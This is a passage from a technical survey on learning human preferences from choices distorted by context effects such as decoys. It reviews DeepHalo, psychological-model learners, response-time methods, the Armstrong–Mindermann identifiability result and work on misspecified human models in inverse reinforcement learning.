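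Such a network may predict well without giving any account of which option affects which. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, address this by returning to the decomposition behind the push–pull model. Their network starts from a description z_j of each option by itself. Each layer averages the current descriptions over the choice set and uses the averages to adjust every option:

new z_j = old z_j + (1/H) Σ Z_h × φ_h(original z_j), with the sum running over H different averages Z_h.

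One layer lets single options affect each other. A second layer adds the effects of pairs of options, and so on, so the designer can limit the size of the groups that have effects by choosing the number of layers. Removing the larger interactions from an ordinary network after training works less well. When Zhang and colleagues did this on artificial data that contained only effects of single options and pairs, the ordinary network fitted far worse than the one with limited layers.

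Made-up market shares for soft drinks illustrate what one can read off the fitted model. Coke and 7-Up split the market 50:50 when only those two are on offer. When Pepsi joins them, Coke falls to 1% and 7-Up stays at 50%. Pepsi's effect on Coke relative to 7-Up is therefore ln(0.01 / 0.50) − ln(0.50 / 0.50) = −3.9. The network recovered this pattern from 2,000 simulated choices for each set of drinks.

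The next table converts their results on real data into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that each model gave to the option people chose, using only held-out choices. The hotel booking and San Francisco trip datasets have no attributes, so the Bradley–Terry model gives each option its own utility there.

| Dataset | Bradley–Terry | Context-free network | Push–pull model | DeepHalo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
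| Hotel bookings | 46.1% | | 46.9% | 47.3% |
| San Francisco, shopping | 17.8% | | 20.8% | 21.7% |
| San Francisco, commuting | 38.7% | | 44.2% | 44.6% |
| London travel | 42.1% | 50.5% | | 52.6% |
| Expedia | 7.2% | 7.6% | | 8.0% |

In the first three datasets, the effects of single options on each other account for 70% to 93% of DeepHalo's gain in log-likelihood. On the shopping-trip data, a version limited to the effects of at most two other options at a time fitted the training data almost exactly as well as a version with no limit. Designers can probably ignore the effects of larger groups of options in data like these.

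The last two rows are a fairer test of whether context matters, because they include RUMnet, a flexible network without context effects. RUMnet achieves about four fifths of the gain on London travel and about half on Expedia. The rest of the gain is an upper estimate of what people's comparisons between options contribute, because a network that takes every option as input will also use one option's attributes to predict the appeal of another. For instance, a long journey time by car means that the destination is too far to walk to.

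A flexible model can also learn the wrong cue. Li and Zhao describe training data in which a user always picked the seller with the best reputation, and that seller was always the fourth of four. Models trained with standard methods often learned only the position. When a fifth seller with a still better reputation appeared, the user chose it, but the model still predicted the fourth. Li and Zhao avoided this by holding the position and comparison terms at zero early in training and then relaxing the limit in steps.

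### What "utility" means when it varies with the set

To recommend the better bike, a learner needs a single utility for each one, and these models don't supply it automatically. The linear context logit worked out above gives at least four answers to the question of how far B is ahead of A:

| Where the utilities come from | B's lead over A |
|---|---|
| A and B together | 0 |
| A, B and D together | +0.41 |
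| The base weights θ alone | +2.67 |
| Each bike scored as a choice set of one | −2.67 |

The model and its predictions are the same in every row. The base weights describe preferences in a choice set whose average lightness is zero, which no shop would have, so they can't be taken as people's "real" preferences. Moving the zero point of the scale would change these weights but not the predictions. Tomlinson and Benson rescale every attribute so that zero is the average in the data, which makes the base weights describe a typical choice set. This zero point is more sensible but still a convention. The last row shows a practical danger, since a system that scores new items one at a time would rank A well ahead of a bike that buyers like equally.

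The push–pull model has the same difficulty. Seshadri and colleagues show how to extract an intrinsic utility for each option, but under their convention it equals the negative of the option's average effect on all the others, so adding an unrelated product to the catalogue can change it. Zhang and colleagues point out that choices reveal only relative effects, meaning the odds between two options when nothing else is available and how those odds change as others are added. The two-option odds could define preference except when they form a cycle, as they do for bikes X, Y and Z.

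Bower and Balzano can give a definite answer because they assume that the true ranking uses every attribute. If people always compared options two at a time, their choices alone could not confirm this assumption, but rankings of longer lists provide some evidence. Of the 20 pairs of districts that appeared in both kinds of data, four had different winners in the direct comparisons and the rankings. Anyone who trains a model on the comparisons has to decide which kind of data to trust, and a better fit to the comparisons won't answer that question.

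A designer who wants a ranking should therefore fix the reference context before fitting, such as a choice between two options or an average over the sets users normally see. The designer can then easily recompute the ranking under another reasonable context. If two options keep their order, the designer can rank them with some confidence, but if they switch, the designer needs either different questions or a theory of which choices reflect what people want.

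## Building a psychological model into preference learning

A learner can rank options from choices that context has influenced by using a theory that separates what people want from how they compare the options in front of them. In 2024, De Peuter and colleagues built such a learner on the theory of Howes and colleagues, in which people combine a rough calculation of each option's value with comparisons of single attributes. Andrew Howes co-authored both papers. The theory assumes a stable utility function, so the learner gives each option one utility, whatever else is on offer. De Peuter and colleagues compared it with Bradley–Terry and the linear context logit on four sets of real choices. Their comparison is the most direct test so far of whether representing context effects improves preference learning.

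### Why the theory is hard to fit

Suppose a traveller is choosing among three hotels described by price and average review rating. The traveller roughly estimates each hotel's value and compares each pair of hotels on price and on rating. These comparisons are error-prone, and each can come out as better, worse or about equal.

A learner trying to infer how much the traveller cares about price and rating has to calculate two averages:

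- To find out what the traveller would conclude from a given set of impressions, the learner averages over every trio of hotels that could have produced them.
- The learner sees the hotels and the choice but not the impressions, so it also averages over every set of impressions that these hotels could have produced.

Three hotels with two attributes give six comparisons. Each comparison has three possible outcomes, so there are 729 patterns of outcomes, and each pattern can occur with any combination of value impressions. A choice among six cars with 21 attributes involves 315 comparisons. Neither average has a usable formula, and the learner must recompute both for every set of utility weights and noise levels it tries.

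### Two networks in place of two averages

De Peuter and colleagues trained two neural networks on simulated choosers, one to approximate each average. We can call them the value network and the choice network.

The value network is trained on simulated examples. Each example has randomly drawn utility weights, noise levels and options, along with the options' true utilities and noisy impressions of those utilities. The network receives the weights, noise levels and impressions, and predicts the true utilities. Training penalizes squared errors, and the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the mean true utility given these inputs. A well-trained network therefore gives the chooser's expected utilities without anyone having to calculate them directly.

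The choice network receives the options themselves instead of the impressions, and predicts how likely the person is to choose each one. It is trained on simulated choices, each of which is the option the value network rates highest. Once trained, it replaces the Bradley–Terry formula. The learner adjusts the utility weights and noise levels to maximize the probability the network gives the observed choices.

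De Peuter and colleagues checked both networks on gambles. In 92% of cases, the value network ranked three gambles in the same order as the slow simulations. The choice network reproduced the range of decoy effects in the original model but responded less to changes in calculation noise, so its noise estimates are not directly comparable with the original model's.

Training also requires an assumption about which options people expect to see, because the chooser's conclusions depend on these expectations. For hotels, the researchers drew trios at random from the 200 hotels behind the original study. Each participant in that study made only one choice, so they can't have learned these expectations from the study itself. *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (2024) also uses neural networks in place of a Bayesian decision-maker, but it infers people's prior expectations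 from their behaviour. A preference learner could try this instead of fixing the expectations in advance.

### Adding learned weight shifts

In the psychological model, one attribute cannot change how much another matters. It cannot represent travellers who care less about price when all the hotels on offer have good ratings, for example, whereas the linear context logit can. De Peuter and colleagues therefore also built a hybrid, which shifts the utility weights before passing them to the choice network:

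shifted weights = w + A × (average attributes of the options on offer).

The matrix A holds the learned shifts. If all its entries are zero, the hybrid is the same as the psychological model. Otherwise w, like the base weights of the linear context logit, does not measure preference independently of context.

### Predicting held-out choices

The hotel data come from a study in which about 600 people each chose from one of six trios designed to produce the attraction, compromise and similarity effects. The district data are the pairwise judgements of compactness described in the previous section. The car data are choices among six hypothetical cars. The last dataset comes from the rental-property experiment. Each person's top-ranked house counts as their choice, and a separate model is fitted to each person.

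The table shows the negative log-likelihood on held-out choices. This is the sum of −ln p over those choices, where p is the probability the model assigned to the chosen option. Lower values are better.

| Dataset | Options per choice | Bradley–Terry | Linear context logit | Psychological model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 3 | 573 | 553 | 536 | 536 |
| Voting districts | 2 | 3432 | 3305 | 3371 | 3276 |
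| Cars | 6 | 7414 | 7290 | 7322 | 7345 |
| Rental properties | 3 | 103669 | 100683 | 100450 | 99147 |

The hybrid scored best or tied for best on every dataset except cars, and its advantage over the existing models on the other three datasets was statistically significant. Bower and Balzano's salient-features model did about as well as Bradley–Terry on all four.

The gains per choice are small. For hotels, the psychological model improves the total log-likelihood by 37, or about 0.06 per choice. The geometric mean probability it assigns to the chosen hotel is 41.4%, compared with 38.9% under Bradley–Terry and 33.3% for guessing. For rental properties, the mean rises from 53.3% under Bradley–Terry to 54.2% with the psychological model and 54.6% with the hybrid.

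The hotel study was designed to produce context effects, so a model that includes them should do well there. The held-out choices come from the same six trios as the training choices. The result shows that the model predicts new people's choices among those hotels, but not how well it would predict choices when a new decoy is present.

The rental data are a better test, because they include a wide range of third options and the separate fits rule out differences between people as an explanation. On these data, the linear context logit achieved 93% of the psychological model's improvement over Bradley–Terry, even though it cannot produce the attraction, compromise and similarity effects together when options have two attributes. Much of the improvement may therefore have a simpler cause than context effects. All the models assumed that utility is linear in each attribute, so a model that allows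 context effects may fit better by approximating a curve. De Peuter and colleagues did not test this by including a context-free model with curved utilities. They also left out the adaptive gain model, which had already fitted the rental experiment well.

In the district data, a decoy cannot explain the improvement, because people saw only two districts at a time. The psychological model can still differ from Bradley–Terry on pairs, because its predictions depend on which district is ahead on each measure as well as how far ahead it is. The linear context logit predicted these choices better than the psychological model, which may again reflect curved utilities.

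The linear context logit did best on the car data. De Peuter and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of training examples. Some attributes, such as price relative to income, depended on the participant, so the researchers could not generate realistic new choice sets and had to train the networks on those in the survey. The linear context logit may also have had an unfair advantage, because this appears to be the survey that showed households vehicles like the one they already planned to buy. But the hybrid can shift its weights in the same way and still did worse, so the networks or the fitting probably explain part of the gap.

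Fitting is difficult even with plentiful training examples, because the search for the best parameters can get stuck at a poor solution. On one held-out portion of the hotel data, 20 fits of the hybrid averaged 0.90 per choice, slightly worse than Bradley–Terry's 0.89. Their standard deviation was 0.06, as large as the entire gain in the table. De Peuter and colleagues therefore fitted the model up to 50 times from different starting points and kept the fit that did best on a reserved part of the training data.

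### Recovering the ranking of districts

The experiments on deliberation models did not show whether a model that predicts choices well also recovers the right utilities. The district data allow a partial check, because small groups of people had separately ranked six longer lists of districts by compactness. De Peuter and colleagues fitted each model to all the pairwise choices, ranked the listed districts by their inferred utilities, and compared these rankings with people's.

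They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for no relation and −1 for opposite orders. If there are no ties, (1 + tau) / 2 is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order.

| Model | Tau without regularization | Tau with regularization | Pairs in the same order, with regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 0.16 | | 58% (none needed) |
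| Linear context logit | −0.36 | 0.29 | 64% |
| Psychological model | −0.17 | 0.62 | 81% |
| Hybrid | −0.04 | 0.53 | 76% |

With regularization, which penalizes parameter values that the researchers consider implausible, the psychological model agreed with people's rankings far better than Bradley–Terry did. Without it, all three context models did worse than Bradley–Terry, and their rankings tended to run opposite to people's. Measuring predictive accuracy would not have revealed this, because the linear context logit predicted held-out district choices much better than Bradley–Terry but, without regularization, produced the worst ranking of all.

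De Peuter and colleagues suspect that participants had different ideas of compactness, and that the flexible models used their extra parameters to fit these differences. They suggest letting utilities vary between people in future work. For this test, they instead chose priors meant to capture the variation as calculation noise. One prior kept the rate of comparison errors close to zero, and another kept the calculation noise very close to 25.

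A noise level of 25 is extreme for this task, where utilities differ by only a few units. Someone with that much noise would learn almost nothing from the calculation and would choose mainly by checking which district is ahead on each measure. The researchers had also trained the networks for this task almost entirely on noise levels below 6, so unless they retrained them, the choice network was operating far outside its training range. The high agreement may therefore depend more on comparisons of single measures, or on how the network extrapolates, than on the balance between calculation and comparison that explains decoy effects.

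The researchers tuned the regularization on one of the six rankings and then included that ranking in the final score. They also report p < 0.001, but a standard two-sided Wilcoxon test on six pairs of values cannot give a p-value below 0.03, so they presumably counted the 25 repeated fits to the same data as separate evidence. The difference between 0.16 and 0.62 is large enough to justify a follow-up, but a convincing replication would fix the priors beforehand and use new rankings.

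### Learning from 25 questions

Most preference learners cannot collect hundreds of answers from one person. To test the models with less data, De Peuter and colleagues replayed the answers of 75 participants in the rental-property experiment. At each step, the learner selected the recorded question with the highest expected information, received the person's answer and updated its estimates of that person's weights and noise levels. After each of 25 questions, the researchers checked how well the learner predicted the remaining answers.

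The psychological model and the hybrid predicted these answers significantly better than the other models from the first question onward. Their lead over the linear context logit was much larger than when all the models had the full data. De Peuter and colleagues explain that the psychological model already includes several of the context effects in this experiment, while the linear context logit has to learn them. The hybrid did slightly better than the psychological model, even with few answers.

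The replay used real answers, which makes it more informative than a simulation, but the setting favours a model of context effects because an ordinary questionnaire might contain far fewer decoys. With only 25 answers, the learners' starting assumptions about parameters also matter a great deal, and some of the context model's lead may come from better starting assumptions unrelated to context.

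The test also measured predictions instead of utilities, even though the experiment provides a natural standard for utilities. Participants were supposed to judge each house by their estimate of its worth minus its rent, so a dollar of either should have counted equally. Comparing the inferred weights with this rule would have shown whether the learner corrected for context or only predicted its effects.

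Choosing the questions was slow with the psychological model and the hybrid. The whole session took 8 seconds per participant with Bradley–Terry, 20 hours on two processor cores with the psychological model, and 40 hours with the hybrid. With the psychological model, a person would wait 48 minutes for each of the 25 questions. The delay comes from searching for the best question while tracking millions of possible parameter combinations, so a learner that fits the model to existing answers would avoid most of the delay.

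Each choice network also accepts only one size of choice set. De Peuter and colleagues trained separate networks for two, three and six options. Combining pairs with larger sets helps to identify context effects, but a designer who wanted to do this would need a network for each size and a way to fit them all with the same utility weights.

### Simulated designers

The remaining three tests had simulated users. In two, the learner asked a designer to choose among candidate designs for a car's crash structure or a water drainage network, and then recommended a design. Over 300 runs of each task, the recommendations came close to the designer's best option, and most of the improvement came in the first 10 questions. In the third, the learner inferred a chemist's priorities and used them to plan how to synthesize 100 molecules. Its top suggestions suited the simulated chemists better than those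 from AiZynthFinder, a planner with a fixed scoring rule.

The simulated users made their choices with the same choice network that the learner used to interpret those choices. These tests therefore show that the learner can recover utilities when its model of the person is exactly right, but not how well it would do with real designers. They also did not include a Bradley–Terry learner, so we cannot estimate from them how much worse the recommendations would be if the learner ignored context effects. The chemistry comparison shows the benefit of knowing the user's priorities at all, but a simpler learner might provide the same benefit.

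### Response times and preference strength

Other researchers have put different cognitive models into preference learners. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) used decision field theory, one of the deliberation models described earlier, in a system that learns from demonstrations. Most recent work uses a simpler relative of that theory, the drift-diffusion model, which covers choices between two options. In this model, evidence drifts toward the better option with random noise, and the person chooses when it reaches a threshold. The drift is faster when the utility gap between the options is larger.

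*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) used this model to learn from response times as well as choices. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, extended the approach to neural-network reward models. If r is half the utility gap on the Bradley–Terry scale and the threshold is 1, then

P(better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2r)) and average decision time = tanh(r) / r.

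A utility gap of 4 means people choose the better option 98.2% of the time, and a gap of 6 means 99.8%. It would take many choices to tell these two gaps apart, but the average decision time falls from 0.48 to 0.33 in the model's units, a drop of almost a third, so the difference can be detected much sooner from response times. In tests with generated images, Sawarni and colleagues recovered rewards more accurately with response times than without them, although they had simulated both the choices and the times.

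The drift-diffusion model uses the Bradley–Terry formula for choices, so it does not include context effects. It does add information about how strongly people prefer an option.

Real response times also depend on things other than preference, such as how fast someone reads. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) therefore uses only the order of response times, and only within groups of similar comparisons, such as those made by the same person. If someone answers one question faster than another, the learner infers a stronger preference on the faster one. In simulations, this method needed 61% to 83% as much data as Bradley–Terry to reach the same performance.

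Two papers use response times to account for differences between people, the problem that De Peuter and colleagues suspected in the district data. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses them to estimate the average utility of a group whose members disagree, without knowing who gave which answer. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a learner that sees only which of two options people chose cannot always adapt to a new kind of person, and shows that adding response times removes this obstacle. Both papers study choices between two options, so using response times to detect decoy effects would require one of the models of deliberation among three or more options.

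### Heuristics, regret and proposals that are hard to judge

A model can be realistic about how people treat attributes and still leave out context effects. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) studies choices about which of two patients should receive a kidney. Its model learns how each person simplifies the information. One participant cared whether a patient had any dependents but cared little about how many. In two studies with 55 participants in total, the model predicted 90% of choices correctly, compared with 89% to 90% for ordinary logistic regression. Its main benefit is that people can inspect the rules it learns. To handle more than two patients, the paper proposes assuming IIA, which would rule out decoy effects.

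Other models change what people are assumed to value. Preference-learning methods usually assume that people comparing clips of an agent's behaviour prefer the one with the higher total reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested alternatives including a regret model, in which people prefer the clip whose behaviour is closer to the best possible. This model still uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but with regret in place of total reward.

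Closer to De Peuter's approach, *More Than Irrational* (2025) infers the limits of a person's memory from their behaviour, so that an assistant does not mistake forgetting for a strange preference. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, consider an assistant that suggests changes to a piece of work, such as computer code, which the user accepts or rejects. (Samuel Kaski is also one of De Peuter's co-authors.) Users may reject a good proposal because it is too hard to check. The probability of acceptance is

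P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ × (V − ρ × g(d)))),

where V is how much the proposal would improve the work, d is how far it departs from the current version, and g converts that distance into difficulty. The constant ρ is how much difficulty puts the user off, and κ is how closely their decisions follow the balance of value and difficulty.

In one of their examples, κ is 1, ρ is 0.5, difficulty is the square of the distance, and the improvement equals the distance. A proposal at distance 2 then has a value of 2 and a penalty of 2, so the user accepts it half the time. A Bradley–Terry learner would rate the proposal no higher than the current version. The proposal that reveals most about ρ is at a distance of about 3, where the user accepts about 17% of the time. An assistant that always suggests what the user is most likely to accept will therefore be slow to learn how strongly difficulty affects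 the user's choices.

Zhu and colleagues tested their assistant only on simulated users, and their model has no third option. But the model addresses a problem that decoys also create, because people's choices depend on both how much they value each option and how easily they can compare the two.

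## When context dependence is part of what people value

Correcting a learner for context effects rests on the assumption that the context should not have influenced the choice, which is sometimes wrong. Srivastava and Schrater's diner, who switches from salmon to steak because frog legs on the menu suggest a good kitchen, comes from Luce and Raiffa's *Games and Decisions* (1957). In the original story the diner dislikes frog legs, so they matter only as a sign of how good the steak will be.

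The economist Amartya Sen described guests who care about manners. One leaves the last apple in the bowl but takes an apple when there are two. Another never takes the largest slice of cake. Offered slices of 100 g and 120 g, this guest takes the 100 g slice. If the host adds a 140 g slice, the guest takes the 120 g slice. In choice data, this looks exactly like a compromise effect. It also breaks regularity, because adding the 140 g slice raises the chance of choosing the 120 g slice from 0 to 1.

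None of these people has made a mistake. The diner learns something about the steak from the frog legs that the word "steak" left out, and a second apple means that taking one no longer deprives anybody else. Bike D, the decoy from the first section, adds nothing to the information on bike B's label, and B is the same bike whether or not D is in the shop. In the theory of Howes and colleagues, the buyer does learn from D, but only about a value that the buyer could have worked out from the labels with more care.

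For the diner, a learner can add kitchen quality as an attribute, so that steak from a good kitchen and steak from a doubtful one become separate options with separate utilities. The cake needs different treatment because the guest's rule is against taking the largest slice, not against eating it. Sen makes the same point with a garden party, where a guest would not rush to the most comfortable chair but would be delighted if the host insisted on it. If an assistant learned from the guest's own choices and then served the cake, it would give the guest the second-largest slice, even though the guest would enjoy the largest more. So an assistant should not always copy a context effect, even one that expresses a real value.

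### From bias to taste

Stuart Armstrong, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives three examples in *Three anchorings* that run from a clear bias to a clear preference. In each, one detail changes how much people will pay for chocolates:

- People first consider the last two digits of their social security number as a price. Those with higher digits then offer more.
- One seller is polite and another is very rude. People offer the rude one less.
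- One batch is delicious and another is disgusting. People offer more for the delicious one.

The first example comes from an experiment, and the other two are Armstrong's predictions. Almost everyone calls the first a bias, and nobody argues that people really value paying amounts close to numbers they have just heard. Almost everyone would call the third a preference. People would disagree about the second, since rudeness does not change the chocolate but may be a good reason not to reward the seller.

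Suppose the detail moves the average offer from $8 to $10 in all three cases. A learner would then need something besides the prices to treat the cases differently. An ordinary decoy seems closest to the social security digits, and the frog legs closest to the taste of the chocolate. The last apple is more like the rude seller, because some people would think the guest who left it was considerate and others would think a good apple had gone to waste.

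### Why behaviour alone cannot draw the line

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the difficulty is general. They model a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π = p(R).

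For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour when given that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour. More observations cannot help identify the reward function, because this is true even if the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

The usual remedy in statistics is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and found that three absurd explanations are among the simplest:

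- The person wants nothing and behaves this way regardless.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do in each situation, and succeeds every time.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do, and fails every time.

Any explanation has to reproduce the behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program that does so. Each of the three absurd explanations adds only a few lines to that shortest program. Simplicity also can't settle whether people want something or its opposite. If a sensible reward and planner fit the data, then so do the negated reward and a planner that minimizes it, and this second explanation is longer by only a couple of minus signs.

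The result holds only for programming languages that can express these steps briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones, because a full account of human bias needs many details, such as why anchoring seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as a plausible want or a plausible mistake, and that these cannot come from observation alone.

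Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest one such assumption, that people make good use of limited time and computing power. Howes and colleagues apply a version of it to decoys. The assumption rules out the absurd planners, because seeking the worst outcome is not a good use of limited time. Armstrong and Mindermann had earlier doubted the idea. They thought it extremely difficult to apply in practice, and noted that it explains biases as good solutions to problems in an ancestral environment, which works only if people's goals match evolution's.

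### Three explanations of the same bikes

The theorem allows absurd explanations, but a decoy dataset has several sensible ones. Suppose 55% of buyers choose bike A over bike B when only those two are on offer. When the decoy D joins them, A gets 45% of the choices between A and B. On the Bradley–Terry scale A leads by 0.20 in the first case and trails by 0.21 in the second. Write the log odds of choosing A over B as

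A's lead in utility + push from the choice process.

The data fix only this sum in each choice set, so the same numbers fit all three of the following accounts.

| | Fixed utility, D misleads | Fixed utility, D helps | Utility depends on the choice set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's lead in utility without D | +0.20 | −0.21 | +0.20 |
| Push toward A without D | 0 | +0.41 | 0 |
| A's lead in utility with D | +0.20 | −0.21 | −0.21 |
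| Push toward A with D | −0.41 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted shares for A | 55%, then 45% | 55%, then 45% | 55%, then 45% |
| Better bike for someone who sees all three | A | B | B |

In the second account, buyers underrate B until they compare it with D and see how good it is. A learner that assumes a fixed utility therefore cannot correct for a decoy without also deciding which choices to trust. The third account is implausible for bikes but correct for the cake guest.

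### What to do with conflicting choices

De Peuter and colleagues keep a stable utility and attribute the conflict to how people compare options. A stable utility can also account for the diner and the guests if the learner describes their options more finely, as "steak from a kitchen that serves frog legs" or "the last apple". But without some limit on redescription, "bike B bought beside bike D" becomes a separate option too. No choice then counts as a context effect, and the model, like the universal logit, makes no predictions about new choice sets. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposed counting two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. This rule separates the last apple from one of two apples and leaves bike B as a single option. However, it relies on a judgement about what is rational, and Armstrong and Mindermann say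 data cannot supply that kind of assumption.

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed in 2009 to draw no conclusion from choices that conflict. In their theory, x is better than y for a person only if the person never chooses y when x is also available. Someone who chooses A when only A and B are available, but B when D is added, has no established preference between A and B, although both rank above D. The theory lets an analyst discard choices when there is independent evidence that the person misunderstood the options.

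Taken literally, the rule would rank very little for people whose choices vary at random, so a learner would need a looser version. This version might rank A above B only if A gets more than half of their combined choices in every context. In the example above, the bikes would stay unranked. If A's true lead were 1, A would get 73% without the decoy and 64% with it, and the rule would rank A first. When the lead is larger than the decoy's shift, the rule gives the same order as correcting for the decoy, and the learner doesn't have to estimate the shift. However, a new context can remove a ranking but never restore one. The rule also fails for the cake guest, who takes 100 g over 120 g in one choice set and 120 g over 100 g in another. It leaves the two sizes unranked even though the guest is following a clear preference.

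In experiments by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, many people chose a bet with a high chance of a small prize over one with a low chance of a large prize, but then put a higher price on the second. Slovic later argued that people often have no ready-made preference and construct one when somebody asks, using whatever the question makes prominent. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) mentions this idea in a passage on biases in survey data, but it is hard to call an answer biased if the person had no earlier preference for it to depart from.

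The digits experiment suggests that preferences are only partly constructed. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec found that people with high digits offered far more for wine and computer accessories, yet nearly everyone offered more for the better of two wines than for the ordinary one. The prices were close to arbitrary, but the ranking was stable. A preference learner could therefore rely on how people rank clearly different options and treat small differences in utility as artifacts of the questionnaire.

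Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also hold that people construct preferences, but from reasons and values that outlast any one choice. They propose modelling a decision in three stages: a person evaluates the options on separate values, weighs those values against each other where possible, and then decides. A bike buyer who lives on the fourth floor may have a settled reason to want a light bike without having a settled view of how much to pay for each kilogram saved. On this account, a decoy affects how the buyer trades off price against weight, but not the buyer's reasons for wanting a light bike.

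They also reject preference matching as the goal. They argue that an AI system should instead meet the standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people it affects should agree on those standards. By that test, an assistant that knows about the decoy should not use it to sell bike B, even if the buyer would happily choose B. The test determines how a system may treat people more convincingly than it determines what they want. A good assistant still has to find out which bike suits the buyer, partly from the buyer's choices. Context can also shift people's judgements about the standards, since Hao and Lewis found decoy effects in some ethical dilemmas.

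### What a wrong model of the person costs

Most evidence on how much misspecification matters comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what an agent wants from a sequence of its actions. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) note that a system needs the true reward function if it is used to understand someone's preferences, but not if it only imitates their behaviour.

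Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a learner could discover the biases. They simulated 12 kinds of agent moving around small grids in search of rewards. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation, and half acted with random noise. The learner inferred the rewards from the agents' moves, and the researchers measured how much true reward a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the inferred rewards. The last column shows how often each method predicted the moves of a perfect agent on new grids.

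| What the learner assumed about planning | Reward collected, average over all agents | Moves predicted, perfect agent |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Noisily rational (the Bradley–Terry formula) | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Learned together with the rewards, starting from a perfect planner | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Learned together with the rewards, with no starting assumption | 2.6% | 72.4% |

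The method in the last row predicted the agents' behaviour best but learned almost nothing about what they wanted, because it had found one of the many wrong pairs of planner and reward that fit their moves. The linear context logit had a milder form of this problem on the voting districts, where it predicted choices well but ranked the districts badly.

Learning the planner helped when the learner also had known rewards or a sensible starting point, but the neural network that represented the planner introduced errors. The researchers recovered 98% of the reward with an exact model of the perfect agent and about 87% with the network. They concluded that learners will need some built-in knowledge of human biases for the foreseeable future.

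*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) used simulations to test what happens when a learner has the wrong model of an agent's bias. Treating a systematically biased agent as noisily rational could be worse than ignoring its behaviour and keeping the initial guess. In many cases, modelling the right type of bias gave much better results, even when the assumed strength was wrong. This suggests that a rough correction for decoy effects could be worthwhile if it is the right kind, although the simulations contained no decoys. A correction with the wrong sign would be a mistake about type.

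They also found that a bias can reveal preferences. In a driving simulation with four possible sets of preferences, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same whatever they wanted, so watching them was no better than guessing among the four. Drivers who planned three steps ahead behaved differently depending on how much they cared about speed. A learner that accounted for their short-sightedness gained about enough information to narrow the four possibilities to two.

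Theorists disagree about how accurate the model of the person has to be. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that when actions are continuous, an arbitrarily small error in the model can produce a huge error in the inferred reward. Their proof uses a contrived person whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions in the dataset. They also proved a reassuring result for people whose choices respond smoothly to reward:

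expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average model error.

The model error is the KL divergence, the average log-likelihood lost per choice by using the wrong probabilities. The constant c measures the curvature of the likelihood with respect to the reward parameters.

In the first section's decoy example, buyers split 60:40 for B although the bikes are equally good. A Bradley–Terry learner with the true utilities would predict 50:50, a model error of 0.020. If utility gaps lie between −1 and 1, c is about 0.16, and the bound on the error in the gap is √(2 × 0.020 / 0.16) = 0.50. The actual error is 0.41, which is within the bound but large enough to reverse many rankings, even though the loss of 0.020 per choice is only a third of what De Peuter and colleagues gained on the hotel data.

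Hong and colleagues also collected demonstrations of a moon-landing game from ten people and trained a network to imitate them. The error in the inferred landing site fell as they moved the assumed model step by step from a near-perfect player to this network. The result is encouraging, but each step mixed in more of a network that already imitated the players. Researchers who improve a model by adding one bias at a time can't be sure that each addition brings it closer to how people behave.

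Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic, concluding in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. They object that Hong and colleagues measured the distance between reward functions badly. By that measure, doubling every reward can look like a large error even though it changes no decision, and two sets of tiny rewards can look close even though they rank everything in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate's measure is zero only when two reward functions rank all courses of action identically. This is the better standard for a recommender, which mainly needs the right order.

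### Mistakes about what was on offer

Even a good model of choice fails if the learner has the wrong choice set. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping keeps them from noticing a cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packets will infer that the shopper likes flashy wrapping and high prices.

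Suppose 30% of shoppers notice only the flashy packet and buy it, while the rest notice both packets and choose the plain one 60% of the time. The flashy packet then gets 58% of sales. From these sales, a Bradley–Terry learner estimates that the flashy packet is preferred by 0.32 log-odds, but among shoppers who notice both, the plain packet is preferred by 0.41.

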